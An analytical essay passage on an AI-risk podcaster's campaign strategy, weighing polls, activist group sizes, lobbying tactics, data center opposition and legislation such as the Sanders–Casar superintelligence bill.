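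A later poll, which the Future of Life Institute released with the Superintelligence Statement, asked about a conditional halt. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current, unregulated course, which Tegmark restated as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show that, because the remaining 95% includes people who are unsure or who want somewhat stricter rules. Both organisations want stricter rules for AI, so their wording deserves careful reading, but a majority in each poll favoured caution.

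Only a tiny share of the people who hold this view act on it. Six in ten American adults is about 160 million people. PauseAI had a little over a thousand members in September 2024, so even if all of them were American, it had about one member for every 160,000 opponents. ControlAI's 195,000 messages represent much wider participation, but even if each came from a different person, only about one opponent in 800 has sent one.

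Elmore said the movement's origins had limited it. The notes don't include her reasoning, but UnHerd's history of the movement is consistent with her explanation. People worried about AI traditionally worked with labs, research centers and think tanks, and they avoided public campaigning partly because they wanted to be taken seriously. On this account, the public stayed out because few people had asked it to take part. ControlAI's figures give her some support, since far more people took part once a group offered them something quick to do.

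Her own organisation, PauseAI US, had offered another reason in its plan for the kits that September. It called its message "a tough, tough sell" because people do not want to hear that industry is putting every life at risk. A third possible reason is that agreeing with a pollster takes a few seconds, and a person can sincerely oppose superintelligence while caring much more about rent or medical bills. If that describes most of the 63%, better organizing will help only a little, and Sherman's effort to make the danger feel personal is aimed at the right problem. He has had little success getting his audience to fund that effort. His appeal for $300,000 stood at $250 in June 2026, although Dads Against AGI had earlier reported raising about $30,000 in a year, mostly from listeners and subscribers.

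PauseAI US wrote in the same plan that people are what really impress politicians, especially "angry, pissed off, motivated people", and that a dollar from every member would be worth more than a few large gifts. Yet by 2026 PauseAI's largest funder was the Future of Life Institute. A comment on *One year of PauseAI UK* praised the British branch's success with members of Parliament and quoted its warning that it had no money past mid-2026.

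### Whether any legislator moved

There is no public evidence that a *For Humanity* listener changed a legislator's mind. Bores and Foster both came on the show, but Bores was already sponsoring the RAISE Act and Foster was already deeply engaged with AI risk. Sherman's plan is for listeners to press legislators, but in these cases the legislators helped him reach the public.

ControlAI's 90 British supporters are better evidence that campaigners can win politicians over, but signing a statement commits a politician to much less than voting for a law. ControlAI also combines messages from the public with briefings by its own staff, so we can't tell from its totals which of the two persuaded anyone. It could find out by comparing offices that received many messages with similar offices that received few. Spread evenly across the 535 members of Congress, 195,000 messages would come to about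 365 each. An office would notice that many, but it is a modest number for a campaign that began in mid-2025.

Campaigners would most like to claim the Sanders–Casar bill as their result, but nobody has traced it to letters or calls from Sherman's listeners. Public concern may well have made the bill more attractive to both sponsors. Casar complained that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". In his office's announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders objected to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" and said the public must decide it, which is close to Sherman's argument about consent. But Sanders has attacked the power of the very rich throughout his career and did not need Sherman's listeners to suggest the argument to him.

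Even legislators who are persuaded may act too slowly. In a December 2025 interview, Sherman and Foster discussed why Congress is "structurally incapable of responding fast enough", according to the interview's notes. On Sherman's timetable, his listeners would have to build a mass movement, win over a majority in Congress and get a treaty negotiated by 2031 at the latest.

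## Why he turned from laws and treaties to business pressure in 2026

On 17 January 2026 Sherman released an interview with Peter Sparber, a lobbyist who had helped the American tobacco industry fight off regulation. Sparber believed that AI companies were using the same methods and that legislators would not stop them. Sherman had spent much of the previous two years trying to reach legislators. By March he was arguing that laws and treaties alone would not be enough. The notes to that month's episode describe victory in Sparber's terms, as "making unsafe AI bad for business".

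### How a rich industry outlasts a law

According to The AI Risk Network's *Why Laws, Treaties, and Regulations Won't Save Us from AI*, Sparber argued that regulation almost always fails against a powerful industry. With money, time and political cover, the industry can resist a law at every stage without winning the argument. While legislators are debating, it tries to delay them, because its lobbying budget can outlast public anger. If the law passes anyway, the industry tries to weaken enforcement, which it can do legally, for instance by contesting each rule in court. It also co-opts the regulators, who may depend on the companies for information and sometimes for their next job.

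According to Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, cigarette company executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to delay by asking for more evidence against smoking rather than attacking the existing evidence. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies behave very differently, because they talk constantly about harms that may come later. Sherman can hardly deny this, since he has always relied on developers' admissions.

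The resemblance is closer in lobbying. In April 2026, *Warning Shots* covered a finding that OpenAI was behind the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. The group presented itself as a grassroots campaign for child safety while pressing Californian parents' groups to accept weaker protections. According to The AI Risk Network, Sherman described the method as building a weaker copy of your opponent and dealing with the copy as if it were the real opponent.

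Sparber's alternative was to confront company boards with risk, liability and uncertainty. A company that expects to pay for the harm its product causes has a reason to test it, and an investor who fears lawsuits may ask to see the tests. Sparber's episode suggests that third-party standards may matter more than legislation. Insurers and customers could insist on them without waiting for Congress. Local resistance delays a company whatever the residents' reasons are.

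These pressures work best on harms that a company would survive. Suppose investors in a company worth $1 trillion think there is a 1% chance that its product will kill everyone. The most they can lose as investors is the company's value, so their expected loss is $10 billion, and nobody would be left to sue. Anthropic raised about $65 billion in a single round in 2026, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Zafiris, Sherman's co-host, said that a valuation that size creates pressure to ship faster and leave safety until later, which means investors are currently pushing companies to be less careful. Liability could still make companies more careful about smaller disasters, and some of that care might carry over to the largest ones.

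Tobacco is also an awkward precedent. In 1998, 46 American states won a settlement from the cigarette makers worth more than $200 billion over 25 years. That was serious financial pressure, but state governments applied it through the courts, 45 years after the meeting at the Plaza. Sherman expects a catastrophe by 2031, so a similar delay would be too long.

### From Sparber to Brussels

Sherman's shows had been moving in this direction before Sparber appeared. About a week earlier, *NVIDIA's CEO Says AGI Is "Biblical"*, from The AI Risk Network, had asked why regulation and treaties "keep falling short" and described data centers as a choke point. In December the network had titled an episode "AI Regulation Is Being Bulldozed". Yet as recently as October, when Russell was the guest, it had called the idea that America is "allergic" to AI rules a "myth".

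Two later guests were less dismissive of government than Sparber. Maxime Fournes, the new chief executive of PauseAI Global, appeared on 31 January. According to the notes for his episode, too, regulation alone will not save us, but the reason given is a lack of enforcement and public pressure. On that view, campaigners should press harder for rules and make sure they are enforced. Fournes saw job losses, harm to young people's mental health and the backlash against data centers as issues that could get the public involved.

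David Krueger, an AI professor who had just founded a nonprofit called Evitable, followed on 14 February. According to the episode notes collected with The AI Risk Network's *My AI Husband* (2026), he believed there were less than five years left to change course, and that AI was a problem of governance and public awareness as well as a technical one. Five years is very little time to negotiate a treaty or win a large lawsuit. Krueger still supported agreements between countries, and argued for them that spring at Sanders's event in Washington.

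Sherman went to Brussels with Berman and the filmmaker Beau Kershaw to help train activists at PauseCon, a conference for PauseAI volunteers from around the world. The AI Risk Network, in its notes to the 15 March episode, summarises the conclusion he reached there as "Nothing is working. Not fast enough. Not at the scale we need." He repeated a complaint he had raised with Elmore in 2024, that most of the public agreed with the movement but almost nobody turned up.

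Sherman adopted Sparber's goal, and the Brussels notes list "financial pain" among the strategies discussed, but he did not adopt the view that legislation is close to useless. The title of the January episode rules out laws, treaties and regulations altogether, whereas Sherman held that they would not be enough "alone".

### Extinction first, or the electricity bill

The main event in Brussels was a debate between Sherman and Max Winga of ControlAI over whether campaigners should lead with extinction or with harms people already feel. The notes don't record who took which side. ControlAI supports only measures that deal with extinction, so Winga probably argued for leading with extinction and Sherman for leading with present harms. If so, Sherman was arguing against the premise of his own podcast, which is still described as "solely about the threat of human extinction".

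*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, credits ControlAI's team of three with using the extinction message to win public support from more than a hundred parliamentarians. But it argues that this is the wrong message for voters, who are more likely to organise, write letters and sign petitions if campaigners start from what already worries them. Jacob Ward, a journalist whom Sherman interviewed in December 2025, had also warned that talking only about extinction alienates the public.

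On 28 March, Philip Trippenbach told Sherman that Google searches about AI and extinction were falling relative to searches about AI and jobs, children and suicide, and that "this isn't fair" might move people more than "we're all going to die". Trippenbach is strategy director of the Seismic Foundation, a group of advertising and public relations professionals who work on AI risk. Search figures are an imperfect guide to what will make people act, because a parent worried about a child's chatbot has something practical to look up, while a person who fears extinction may not know what to search for.

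Campaigners may not have to choose between warning about existential risk and warning about immediate harms. The forum post cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms. The order in which a campaigner raises the two dangers may therefore matter less than the debate implied.

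What the campaign then asks for matters more. In spring 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national data center moratorium "to ensure the safety of humanity". According to The Washington Times (2026), construction would stop until national safeguards protected workers' jobs and privacy and dealt with environmental harm. A government could meet those conditions while alignment remained unsolved, and construction would resume. That is a good reason to keep extinction in the demand, even for someone who leaves it out of the first sentence.

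### Data centers as a brake

The fight over data centers best shows how business pressure might work. Elena Schlossberg, whom Sherman interviewed in May, founded the Coalition to Protect Prince William County in northern Virginia after Amazon proposed a data center campus there in 2014. The campus needed a new transmission line. Because the law treats such lines as public infrastructure, a utility can take private land to build one and then charge the public for it, and Schlossberg objected to this. Her coalition showed that 97% of the line's power would go to Amazon and drew up a policy to make the company pay. The coalition lost at first but won after four years.

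She wants to use the same method against AI. She believes the industry carries too much debt for its revenue and would build less if it had to pay for its own power. She told Sherman that people with a blank check choose the Porsche, but settle for the Ford Focus when they have to pay. This is a specific way to make a product bad for business, and it doesn't require anyone to agree about superintelligence. But it would make all AI more expensive, safe or unsafe, so it gives a company no particular reason to become safer.

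Her county also shows how little local victories may achieve. The coalition changed who paid for a power line, but after twelve years of opposition the county had about 130 data centers in operation and another 130 planned.

Jon Billow, who helps run BNS, a firm that makes and installs electrical equipment for data centers and ships, told Sherman in May that construction was already running years behind the industry's promises. A large site needs permits, a grid connection, power equipment, cooling and chips all at once. Billow said the orders for critical power equipment all ultimately went to roughly five manufacturers, all of them overloaded. More towns were also requiring data centers to generate their own power, so developers also had to wait for turbines and find electricians with rare skills.

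Billow put total American data center capacity at about 50 gigawatts, of which AI used roughly a quarter, or 12.5 gigawatts. Around five more gigawatts were under construction, and another seven to twelve were in the backlog. Even if AI got all of this new capacity, its total would only a little more than double, while the AI companies were talking about growing tenfold. When Sherman asked how long a project promised in one year would really take, Billow guessed five to seven years.

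Counted from May 2026, that estimate of five to seven years gives 2031 to 2033, but Sherman expects a catastrophe between 2028 and 2031. If a dangerous system needs the new data centers, the shortage may already delay it past 2031, which would make his forecast too early. If it can run in existing ones, blocking new sites will not prevent the catastrophe.

### Where the brake slips

Local resistance slows the whole industry only if the industry is short of building sites. According to Billow, the shortage is of equipment, and a town that turns away a data center does not reduce the equipment supply. Manufacturers can sell the same transformers and switchgear to a developer in the next county or abroad. A national moratorium would prevent construction in the next county, but not abroad.

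Delay has a similar weakness, because a developer who is waiting several years for power equipment might lose little by waiting 18 months for a permit at the same time. *Warning Shots* reported in April that Maine had passed an 18-month moratorium and that at least twelve other states were considering one. Shapira conceded on the show that such friction was imperfect and that China was not imposing it on itself, but he supported it because he thought some was better than none.

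Schlossberg answered the worry about China by saying that Virginia alone has more data centers than China does. But the number of data centers is a poor measure of computing power, and we can't infer from it what China would build during an American pause. Gains in efficiency also weaken a strategy of restricting AI's energy. Google reported a sixfold gain in March, and if it applied across the industry, the 12.5 gigawatts already in use could do the work of 75. The AI Risk Network took the news as the end of the argument that AI needs too much energy to be dangerous.

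So far the pressure has more clearly affected what executives say than what they build. *Panicking Tech Execs Try to Pivot Message on AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they were changing their message by late August under "intense pressure", but Wilkins considered the new message as misleading as the old one.

### Liability needs law too

*Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive*, another forum post, argues that despair about AI regulation is mostly an American habit. It does not mention Sherman, but it answers much of what Sparber told him. The EU, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have all passed laws on AI in the past three years. China's laws cover deepfakes, labelling and AI agents, which undermines the claim that competition with China makes regulation impossible. The post adds that countries agreed on rules for nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War,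 when relations between the great powers were worse than they are now.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks governments cannot regulate AI, but a weaker one to Sherman, who wants them to stop frontier development. The post describes the international consensus as a minimum that covers transparency, fairness and explainability. A company can follow such rules and keep developing frontier AI, as it can under New York's RAISE Act.

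The post's stronger objection is to the means. It agrees with Sparber that companies respond to money, but concludes that industry standards and ethical guidelines are poor substitutes for class actions and punishment, which require legislatures to define duties and courts to enforce them. In April, *Warning Shots* discussed an early test, a criminal investigation of OpenAI by Florida's attorney general. A user had exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT about planning a school shooting, and OpenAI argued in its defence that the information was available elsewhere. If a court accepts that defence, such cases will do little to make unsafe AI expensive, and campaigners will have to ask a legislature for a stricter rule. Sparber's methods for wearing down a regulator would work just as well against a liability bill.

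Politicians also became more willing to act as the year went on. In March the network counted around 40 members of Congress who had expressed serious concern about AI. In August Sanders wrote to the heads of three leading AI companies, asking them to pause. *If you don't think AI can wipe out humanity* (Obeidallah, 2026) quotes his letter: "Stop building machines that humans cannot control." The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence followed in September, and on the 15th Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. In Britain, more than a hundred politicians now support ControlAI's campaign.

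These moves are evidence against the idea that politicians will not listen, but they are consistent with Sparber's view. Sparber would expect politicians to produce letters, speeches and bills, and the industry to outlast them. None of the moves requires a company to stop anything. Even the data center moratorium divided Democrats, and The Blaze reported that Senator John Fetterman rejected it immediately. Sparber would be shown to be wrong about AI only if a law passed and survived its first few years of enforcement.

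The bills also suggest that law and business pressure are not entirely separate options. Local resistance to data centers had spread across the country before the moratorium bill, giving legislators a cause to take up. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) calls for a "pincer movement" of organized labor and state regulation. Sparber's list omits unions, though the electricians whom Billow describes as scarce could delay work at a site more effectively than most protesters. But Shapira has pointed out that data centers have raised electricians' pay, so electricians who refused to build them would be giving up some of the best-paid work available.

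### A halt by more routes

Sherman still wanted a halt after he changed his mind about how to get one. Shortly after the Sparber interview, The AI Risk Network's *They Know This Is Dangerous... And They're Still Racing* still asked its audience whether to pause AI "even if others refuse". In April he backed a national moratorium, which only a government could impose, and that month's notes to *Warning Shots* still linked to the Center for AI Safety's page for contacting legislators. The notes to his 2026 episodes contain no retraction of his calls for a pause or a ban on superintelligence. He has added business pressure to his earlier methods but has not explained how higher costs for the companies would lead to a lasting halt.

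In his latest known statement on strategy, the June episode with Ladish, Sherman argued that the lesson of the data center revolts was "agency", according to The AI Risk Network. When a town in Indiana or New Jersey stops one of the largest companies on earth, he said, it becomes harder to believe that the public is powerless. He had told Roher in April that most people already understood the risk and felt unable to do anything about it. Showing people that they can act is a better reason to support the revolts than the hope of depriving AI of power, because it holds even if the company builds somewhere else.

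The strategy depends on residents going on to care about frontier AI after they have won their local campaigns. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* doubts that the industry's opponents can unite, because some fear extinction while others think the warnings are hype. Many local campaigns also focus on water use, a problem the article considers greatly exaggerated, so Sherman could end up relying on allies whose main complaint is wrong. He asked Schlossberg how people at one of her meetings would react to ten minutes on extinction. She replied that suppliers and technologists she had met saw the danger once someone explained the full picture, but she did not describe trying this with residents.
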